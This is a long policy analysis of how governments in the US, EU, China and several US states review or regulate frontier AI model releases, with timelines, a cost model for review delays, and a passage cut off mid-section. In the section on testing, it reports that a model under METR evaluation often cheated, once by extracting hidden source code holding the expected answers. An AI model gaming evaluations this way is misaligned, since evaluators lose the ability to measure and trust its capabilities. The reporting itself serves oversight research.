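On 17 July, CNBC reported that this choice was moving to the government. Under a new programme called Gold Eagle, companies would need the government's agreement before including partners in a model launch, according to a summary by Quartz (2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the report to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Quartz's summary contains at least one error, since it describes Fable 5 as still restricted when it had returned almost three weeks earlier.

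A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' AI releases, and that developers work with it voluntarily and alone decide the "timing and scope" of a release.

CNBC's sources described control over early partners, while the White House's denial was mainly about releases. If the word "scope" in the denial also covered partners, the denial is hard to believe, because Lutnick had attached a list of permitted Mythos 5 users to his letter of 26 June. The records index later showed that officials kept sending developers the names of cleared partners until at least 17 September.

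The government's choices also affected customers abroad. Anthropic had planned to extend Mythos access to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. When Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, the approved list consisted of US institutions, and Anthropic was still negotiating over the rest. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models. US companies had trouble finding out how to qualify for the trusted partner programme. Membership had become one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

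### Later launches

The companies at the White House meeting on 4 August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to the voluntary framework, as Nolan reported. These four therefore made their later launches under an arrangement they had accepted, at least in principle.

On 7 August, OpenAI itself slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it thought the model might reach the company's Critical level for cyber capability. OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test Astra. That same day, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that companies still did not know how long a government review would take.

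On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. Two days later the company released Astra to organisations in its Daybreak programme, with access for paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

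The government reviewed Astra before its release, as Axios reported, but it is much less clear how long the review took or what it changed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, describes stronger safeguards and closer monitoring but does not mention the review. If officials began testing only after the 7 August announcement, they had at most 27 days before the launch, which would be within the order's 30-day limit.

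Astra's release went more smoothly than GPT-5.6's, although OpenAI rated Astra the more dangerous model. OpenAI may have already done what the government would have asked, by delaying the launch and restricting access to the riskiest capabilities. The framework may also have made the process more routine. Either way, the government could have influenced the release substantially without any public request, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that influence from the company's own caution.

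Anthropic made a similar arrangement on 1 September, when it launched Fable 5.1 for the public and kept Mythos 5.1 for selected organisations, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). It had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same way before the export controls, so the arrangement alone is not evidence of government pressure.

The accounts of Astra leave unclear whether officials reviewed Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 or Meta's Muse Wonder, how long any review took, and what it changed. A launch without a public dispute would not show whether a review took place, because officials might have finished within the developer's own schedule, or the model might have fallen below the secret threshold.

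### Is this a licensing system?

Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic legally needed a licence to provide two of its models to foreigners and faced criminal penalties if it did so without one. The dispute is about whether the government's actions since then also amount to an approval requirement.

The administration denies that it approves releases. When Axios reported the go-ahead for GPT-5.6, a White House official objected to the term and said, "No such permission is required or granted." The official pointed out that the June order rules out mandatory licensing and that companies choose whether to join tests and meetings. OpenAI's account gives this some support, because the company described its staggered release as voluntary and contrasted it with the treatment of Anthropic.

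Officials have also defended their actions on the merits. A Commerce Department spokesman told Semafor that the government had resolved its concerns about Mythos 5 in just two weeks. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for the scrutiny. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports him as saying that Amodei came to Washington in April and in effect announced that he had created a cyber weapon. These arguments explain why officials might want to hold a model back, but they do not show that a developer was free to refuse.

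The administration has not kept to its own stated position either. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing, when the controls on Anthropic ended, that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" was accurate in that case because a licence requirement was ending. But according to Axios' source, he also wanted GPT-5.6 "approved", although no licence requirement applied to that model.

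The Center for American Progress accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that together they mean the government now sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets it early, and determines when the public can have it. The group's main fear is favouritism. An administration could secretly clear one political party's national committee as a trusted partner and leave out the other, or secretly hold back one company's model while letting a rival's through. The group does not allege that either has happened. It also does not oppose the power to restrict models. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions with disclosure and access to the courts.

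*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, uses much the same label for a different complaint. Published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, it calls the system a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and objects that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to qualify. This was a fair description in June. Anthropic received an order without an explanation, and OpenAI was surprised by the terms of its preview after a month of talks. The August framework may have made the requirements clear to participants, but outsiders cannot check.

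Dean Ball, a former senior fellow at the foundation who also describes an "informal" licensing regime, has an interest in the outcome because he is moving to OpenAI. He announced the move on a Cognitive Revolution episode listed as *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. His interest does not weaken the argument, since the Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion from the opposite side of politics.

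The strongest evidence that developers needed government approval concerns early partners. Officials sent developers lists of cleared customers, and any customer not on a list had to wait. This meets the test of a consent rule, under which the lack of an answer counts as a refusal.

The evidence for de facto approval is weaker for public launches. OpenAI did wait for a go-ahead before launching GPT-5.6, but that was one model, during the gap between the order and the framework. The accounts of Astra do not show officials deciding its launch date. Anthropic faces more explicit pressure, because the Commerce Department has said it may restore the licence requirement if the company does not keep its promises about future releases.

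A developer could settle the question by launching a model over the government's objection, but in June Anthropic complied with the order within hours and OpenAI accepted the request.

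## What do the European Union, China and US states require, and by when?

In China, a company must wait for government approval before it opens a generative AI service to the public. The European Union and the US states that regulate frontier models instead require developers to submit or publish certain documents by fixed dates. A developer that has done so can launch without waiting for the government to respond.

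The EU and US states decide which models to regulate by how much compute was used to train them, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). China's rules apply when a model is offered to the public as a service.

| Regime | Trigger | What the developer must provide | Deadline | Must it wait for an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than 10^25 FLOP, or a decision by the European Commission | A notification, and a model report if it follows the Code of Practice | Notification within two weeks of knowing the model will cross the threshold; report by the EU launch | No |
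| China | A generative AI service for the public in mainland China | A security assessment and an application | Before the public launch | Yes |
| California, since January 2026 | More than 10^26 FLOP | A public transparency report | By the day of deployment | No |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 FLOP | The same kind of report, and registration of the company | Report by the day of deployment; registration by 1 January 2027 | No |

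### European Union

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose effects on health, security or society could spread widely through the EU market. Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have the "high impact capabilities" needed for this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also decide to put a model trained with less compute in this class.

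#### Notification before training

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), companies can estimate the total computing power in advance because they allocate it before a large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin then, so the notification may be due before training has started.

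The notification is short. It gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how the developer estimated it. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute use, because later training counts towards the total.

The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Act itself requires developers to give notice once they know the threshold will be met.

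A developer can argue in its notification that its model doesn't belong in the class. The best argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced. That standard rises as the field advances, so the argument is stronger for a model just over 10^25 FLOP than for one far above it. The developer can make the argument even before training, using forecast benchmark scores. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as managing the risk, not as proof that the risk is absent.

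Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer these arguments. The developer can carry on while it waits, but it must still meet all the duties for systemic-risk models.

The Commission counts everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, so further post-training updates an existing model and does not require a new notification. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so they would probably count as one model in Europe even though the company sold them as two products. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk begins with the pre-training run and lasts as long as the model is in use.

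#### The model report

The Act sets out duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice fills in the detail for companies that sign it. The code's safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk. Before placing such a model on the market, signatories must send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the report describes the model and how the developer assessed and reduced its risks.

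The code lets a signatory acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version explaining why it decided to go ahead. A company that has just reached the threshold has an earlier deadline for its safety framework, which it must confirm within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model reaches the market.

Signing the Code of Practice is optional, and companies can show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign. Companies that do not sign must still evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but the code's deadline for a model report does not apply to them.

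The relevant launch date is when the developer first makes the model available in the EU in the course of business, whether or not it charges. A limited preview can therefore bring the deadline forward if an early customer is in the EU. Some internal use can also bring it forward, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* includes models that a company uses for internal processes essential to a product or service it provides to others.

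#### The power to restrict or recall

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", request that a developer restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

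The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus changed parts of the Act in 2026, but the official text as at 27 July shows no changes to the threshold, the two-week deadline or the power of recall.

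This is a notification system because a developer may sell its model without a reply from the Commission, even if officials never open the file. To stop a launch, officials must act and have grounds for doing so. But a developer that follows the guidelines will have told them about the model months before its release, which leaves time to ask questions. A company that expects a recall may also choose to delay, although the law would permit it to launch.

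### China

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which in practice covers almost any public chatbot.

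The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, has set up a separate and stricter filing procedure for generative AI. A company submits its service for examination and opens it to the public after the CAC has accepted the filing. The text of Article 17 could also be read as requiring only notification, because it refers to earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, which ask companies to file within ten working days of *starting* a service.

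Baidu, the Chinese search company, introduced its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but limited it to invited users. It opened the chatbot to everyone on 31 August, two weeks after the new rules took effect, once the authorities had cleared a first group of companies.

#### The steps and the tests

The company first assesses its own service, or pays an outside body to do so. It then applies to the internet regulator of its province. The application includes the assessment report, the terms of service, the rules its staff used to label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial office checks the documents and can try out the service. If the office is satisfied, it sends the application to the CAC in Beijing, which does its own review. A successful service receives a filing number, and the CAC adds the service to a public list.

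The pass marks come from a technical document that TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, issued in early 2024. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document set these minimum scores:

- **Training data.** Reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- **Answers.** The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
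- **Refusals.** The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it ought to refuse.
- **Excessive refusals.** It may refuse no more than 5% of the questions that it ought to answer. These include questions about China's political system and history, so a model cannot pass by declining everything that sounds political.

The test questions cover 31 risks. Some, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, are familiar in other countries. The first group of risks concerns content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state.

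A company that builds a product on a model with a filing number can usually register with its local office, which is a shorter process than filing. Under the 2024 document, companies that built on someone else's foundation model were supposed to use one that had completed the filing. This keeps foreign models out of public Chinese products unless they have completed it too.

#### Waiting times and numbers

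The published rules set no maximum time for the whole procedure. The older rules on algorithms give officials 30 working days to process a complete filing, but reviews of generative AI services have often taken longer. An employee at a Chinese start-up told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its peers for advice, made adjustments and passed the second time. The process took months.

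The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. It accepted more services in 2025 than in the previous year and a half, which suggests that the procedure can handle large numbers. These totals don't show how many applicants failed, gave up or were still waiting.

#### Why this is approval, and what it omits

A Chinese developer must keep its service closed to the public until it has a filing number, even if it hears nothing from regulators, or risk an order to shut down. The term "filing" is misleading because it sounds like a notification, much as "voluntary" can be misleading in the United States. But the Chinese procedure is more open about what an applicant must do, with published pass marks, a known sequence of offices and a public list of results. An American developer outside the federal framework has none of this information about its own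 government's tests.

China's measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train a model of any size, use it internally or sell it only abroad without approval under them. It is less clear whether publishing a model's weights requires approval, because the rules regulate services and a download may not count as a service.

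The tests also have little to do with the dangers that led the US government to hold models back. They mainly check what a model says, and none measures how well it can break into computer networks, so a model that is very good at this could still pass. China has the firmest requirement to wait for approval among these regimes, but its approval is weak evidence that a model is safe in the sense US officials meant.

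### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The enacted text, California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a model can cross the threshold after its initial training.

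The state threshold is ten times the European one. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would come under the EU's presumption but would not count as a frontier model in California, however capable it was. The legislature expected its definition to become outdated, so California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them.

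#### What California developers must publish

A developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card containing this information meets the requirement, so the law adds little or no delay for a company that already publishes one on launch day.

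"Deploy" means making a model available to a third party for use, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a model to government testers therefore does not trigger the reporting requirement. A limited preview for customers probably does, because they use the model for their own work. If so, a developer must publish its report on the first day of the preview, which can be weeks before the general release. The developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

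Whether or not they launch a model, large developers must also publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

None of these requirements lets California block a model's release. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) says the law focuses on transparency and risk management and creates no new liability for harm. The law can still delay a release, because the state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. If a developer has promised not to release a model until certain safeguards are working, releasing it earlier could break the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company large enough to face it, so the company may worry more about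 damage to its reputation.

#### New York's registration

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 was stricter than the amended law. It prohibited deployments that posed risks of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation. The governor had negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert.

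New York's amendment to the RAISE Act repealed the original article and replaced it with one that closely follows California's (New York State Senate, 2026). The new article has the same 10^26 trigger, $500 million revenue test and transparency report deadline. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Older summaries that describe a ban on dangerous deployments are out of date.

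New York added one duty that looks like a licence. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The duty therefore applies to training and internal use as well as release.

The statement is much less demanding than that wording suggests. A company gives its names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but no test results. The Act gives officials no power to refuse a statement because they think a model is dangerous. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes or the model gets a new owner. A company that operates without one owes $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the costs. A developer must file the statement but can do so long before a launch and without showing anyone a model.

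New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported. A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The registration office can write further rules on reporting and publication, so the list of required documents may grow.

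#### After something goes wrong

The regimes differ more in their deadlines for reporting incidents. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California gives them 15 days. Both require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company operating in all three places needs a procedure that can meet the shortest deadline for each kind of incident.

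### Illinois, and the chance that Congress overrides the states

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. It is the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The duties on disclosure to the state and protection for whistleblowers begin on 1 January 2027, and those on safety frameworks and audits follow on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

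Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three laws. Levi and colleagues call them part of a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard. For release dates, "national standard" fits better, at least for California and New York, because one report published on time can satisfy both. The laws differ on details such as audits, registration and incident deadlines.

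*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends the states' general approach. It argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.

The federal government has tried to limit these laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself; a court or Congress would have to set the law aside. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

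In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Developers would then have one set of disclosure duties instead of several.

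A Senate draft bill reported in September would override state AI laws, create a legal duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If Congress passed it, developers would no longer have to meet several state filing requirements, but they would face an express federal power to stop a release, which no state has.

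New York opened its registration after both drafts appeared, so a developer planning for 2027 has reason to prepare for the state deadlines while monitoring Congress.

### One release on all the calendars

Suppose a company with annual revenue above $500 million decides on 11 January 2027 to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It has signed the EU code and published a safety framework. It plans to give the model to US partners on 1 September and launch it publicly in the United States and the EU on 29 September. It also wants to offer a chatbot in mainland China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs, and it assumes the Chinese review will take six months.

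The company can meet every European and state deadline without moving its launch, but Chinese officials need a working service to review, and the company will not have one until July. The table assumes that the laws stay as they were in late 2026 and that the model is a covered frontier model under the US federal order.

| Date | Step | What is due | Must the company wait for an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
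| 1 January 2027 | The company is already operating in New York | New York disclosure statement; first Illinois duties begin | No |
| 25 January | Two weeks after the decision on compute | Last day to notify the European Commission | No |
| 1 February | Pre-training starts | EU duty to assess and reduce systemic risk begins | No |
| 1 July | Staff start using the model | Risks from internal use go into the next regular summaries for California and New York | No |
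| 15 July | A test version of the chatbot is ready | Application to a provincial office in China | Yes, for the Chinese launch |
| 2 August | Earliest start of the 30-day US federal window | Voluntary access for federal officials | Not by law, though officials have cleared early partners in practice |
| 1 September | US partners receive the model | California and New York transparency reports | No |
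| 29 September | Public launch in the United States and the EU | EU model report, or an interim version | No |
| 20 October | 15 business days after the EU launch | Full EU model report, if the company sent an interim version | No |
| 1 January 2028 | The model is on sale | Illinois duties on safety frameworks and audits begin | No |
| 15 January 2028 | Earliest Chinese launch, if the review takes six months | Filing number from the CAC | Yes |

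## How long does a review take, and what does waiting cost?

The 2027 calendar allowed 30 days for the US review and six months for the Chinese one. There have been too few US reviews to give a reliable average. In June 2026 Anthropic's two models were off the market for 19 days, and 12 days passed between the start of GPT-5.6's preview and reports of its clearance. Outside testers, who have a longer record, have usually had between three days and three weeks with a new model since early 2025.

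### How long testers get

The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected published testing times up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and the blogger spot-checked it. Many developers publish no testing times, so the list may not represent normal practice. These are some of its entries:

| Model | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own | 7 days |
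| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Britain's AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | A one-week window |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Britain's AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | A one-week window |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks. None of these tests lasted that long. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, first received a version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

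Several testers said they now get days where they once had weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Britain's institute may not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic at all, according to reports in September cited by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

The length of a review in days also overstates how much testing happens. Axios found that testers often share a single connection to the model with a cap on its use, and that they reach the cap before they can run large tests. Small tests can mislead, and Britain's institute warned in July that lower-budget evaluations may understate a model's cyber capabilities, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A developer in a hurry could therefore give testers more computing power to let them do more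 in the same number of days.

Some questions stay open even with good access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final version, a copy without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. Sol often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust, although other evidence persuaded it that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

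### Testing time and decision time

A review also includes time when nobody is testing, some of it spent waiting for the developer. While testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR sent OpenAI a list of questions on 5 November and got answers to the most critical ones on 10 November.

The rest of the review is the wait for a decision after testing. Much of Anthropic's 19 days, for example, went to negotiations and a new classifier. The public accounts of that case and of GPT-5.6 do not show when testing ended and when officials decided, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how long each stage took. The distinction matters because more staff and computing power can shorten testing but do little to speed up a decision that has no deadline.

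Supporters of quick reviews have suggested periods close to what testers already get. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wants reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks", according to Carvao in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*. An article in Lawfare, a site on national security law, suggests that developers might agree to voluntary federal testing two or three weeks before general release. Either period would allow enough time for tests of the usual length but leave little for a slow decision.

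Developers sometimes choose to hold models back for longer than that. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a six-week delay to build better safeguards for its latest model, and said the company might extend it in January (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). OpenAI slowed a rollout in September after its tests revealed worrying autonomous behaviour (Scripps News, *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed*, 2026).

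The delay caused by a government review should be counted from the date the developer would otherwise have launched the model. If the model needs six more weeks of safety work anyway, a 30-day review during those weeks adds no delay.

### Sales postponed and sales lost

Suppose a bank wants a new model to check its software, but the model is still in review. If no rival will match it for two years, the bank will probably wait, and the developer will get the same money a few weeks late. If a rival releases an equally good model next week, the bank may buy that one, build its systems around it and never buy the first.

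Leading developers often release models close together. In September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before OpenAI released Astra. A company with a three-month lead loses a third of it in a 30-day delay.

A frontier model is also its company's best product for only a short time. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.4 after six weeks. If the successor's launch date stays fixed, each day of delay shortens that time by a day. If the delay pushes back the successor too, the model gets its full time as the best product, but every later model arrives late.

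A delay does less damage if all competitors face it, but the US framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, and it does not bind Chinese developers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argued that the June restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. Stratfor published this forecast four days after the GPT-5.6 preview opened, too early to know whether customers would switch.

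### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a finished model that would earn a margin of $20 million a day, meaning revenue minus the cost of running the model. For each day of delay, the developer permanently loses 40% of that margin, or $8 million, and collects the other 60% later.

The review takes 14 days with probability 0.6, 30 days with probability 0.3 and 60 days with probability 0.1. The mean is:

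0.6 × 14 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.1 × 60 = 23.4 days

At $8 million a day, the expected loss is about $187 million.

| Length of review | Probability | Loss if it happens | Share of the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.6 | $112 million | $67 million |
| 30 days | 0.3 | $240 million | $72 million |
| 60 days | 0.1 | $480 million | $48 million |

The postponed sales matter little by comparison. They average about $281 million, and receiving that money late would cost less than $3 million at 10% annual interest. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the 40%, which is also the number a developer is least likely to know in advance.

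The expected loss is two-thirds higher than the $112 million a planner would estimate from the most likely review time, 14 days, because some reviews take longer. The 60-day review happens one time in ten but accounts for about a quarter of the expected loss. A firm limit of 30 days would save $24 million on average. Cutting the usual review from 14 days to 10 would save less, $19 million, even though it would affect six times as many reviews.

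Slow reviews matter even more if customers lose patience. Suppose the developer permanently loses 20% of its margin during the first 14 days, 40% from day 15 to day 30, and 80% after that. The expected loss falls to $155 million because short delays cost less, but the 60-day review accounts for 43% of it. These assumptions are probably closer to a market in which a rival's next release is only weeks away.

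### Choosing a launch date

In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. A developer that announces a release date before the review ends must decide how much time to allow for it.

If a company sets a release date that falls before clearance, it will miss the date and may have to apologise to customers, pay penalties and repeat its marketing. Setting the date too late leaves a cleared model unused until then. The company loses the days before clearance whatever date it chooses, so they don't affect the choice.

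Let *s* be the extra cost of each day the launch slips past the announced date, and *h* the cost of each day a cleared model sits idle. The rule is to choose the earliest date by which the probability that the review has finished is at least:

*s* / (*s* + *h*)

If a day of slipping costs three times as much as an idle day, the company should plan for the 75th percentile of review times. In the example, the review has a 60% chance of finishing by day 14 and a 90% chance of finishing by day 30, so day 30 is the first date that reaches 75%.

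The rule works because moving the announced date one day later has two possible effects. If the review has already finished, the company pays for one more idle day. If it hasn't, the company avoids one day of slipping. When a day of slipping costs three times as much as an idle day, the extra day is worth adding only if the chance that the review is unfinished is more than one in four.

The next table compares four dates, counting an idle day as one unit of cost and a day of slipping as three.

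| Announced date | Expected cost of idle days | Expected cost of slipping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 14, the most likely length | 0 | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| Day 23, close to the mean | 5.4 | 17.4 | 22.8 |
| Day 30 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 18.6 |
| Day 60, the longest review | 36.6 | 0 | 36.6 |

Planning for the worst case is the most expensive choice here, because the model would usually sit idle for weeks. Day 30 remains the best choice as long as a day of slipping costs between 1.5 and 9 times as much as an idle day.

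A company can avoid the problem by announcing nothing until it has clearance. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 and gave the public about two days' notice, which left its customers little time to prepare.

### Reviewing a model before it is finished

The simplest schedule puts the review after post-training. With six weeks of post-training and four weeks of review, the model is ready in ten weeks.

A developer can shorten the whole process from ten weeks to eight by submitting a near-final version at the end of week three. Officials review that version during weeks four to seven, while post-training continues until the end of week six. They then test the final version during week eight.

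| Weeks | Review after post-training | Review during post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Post-training | Post-training |
| 4–6 | Post-training | Post-training; officials review the near-final version |
| 7 | Review | Officials finish that review |
| 8 | Review | Officials retest the final version |
| 9–10 | Review | The model is ready to launch |

With the early review, officials can also find a serious problem in week five, when the developer can still fix it during post-training, rather than in week nine, when the developer would have to reopen a model it thought was finished.

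#### What the retest must catch

In the retest, testers have to establish whether the conclusions about the early version still hold for the model customers will use. Post-training may have added skills in the last three weeks, so testers should repeat the tests on which the early version came closest to a danger threshold. They also need to retry attacks that got past the earlier safeguards and look for new weaknesses the fixes introduced. The final product may have new tools or a larger computing budget, either of which can make the same model more capable.

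Testers must also check that they have the right version of a model and that it works properly. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it received an early version on 4 November and another on 7 November, then learned on 11 November that the second was to be considered final. A day later it learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

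The work on the early version was still useful. METR examined failed attempts from that version and found seven faulty tasks in its own test suite. Removing them raised its estimate of the final model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes but did not change its view of the risk. Finding such faults early leaves more of the final week for testing the model itself.

A one-week retest cannot repeat a four-week review, so officials have to start again if the model has changed enough. If a large change in the final version leads to a new four-week review after the retest, the process takes 12 weeks, two more than if the developer had waited to submit. On average, early submission is faster only if the chance of starting again is below 50%. A developer that expects major changes late in post-training should submit later.

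Testers who already know a company's systems could retest its models faster. Johnson reports that Anthropic has placed staff from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models. For the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, METR (2026) argues in a progress report that regular assessments of a whole company are more promising than assessing one model at its launch. Regular assessments would take some work out of the launch schedule, but officials worried about a new model's hacking skills would still need to test that model.

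### The cost of not knowing

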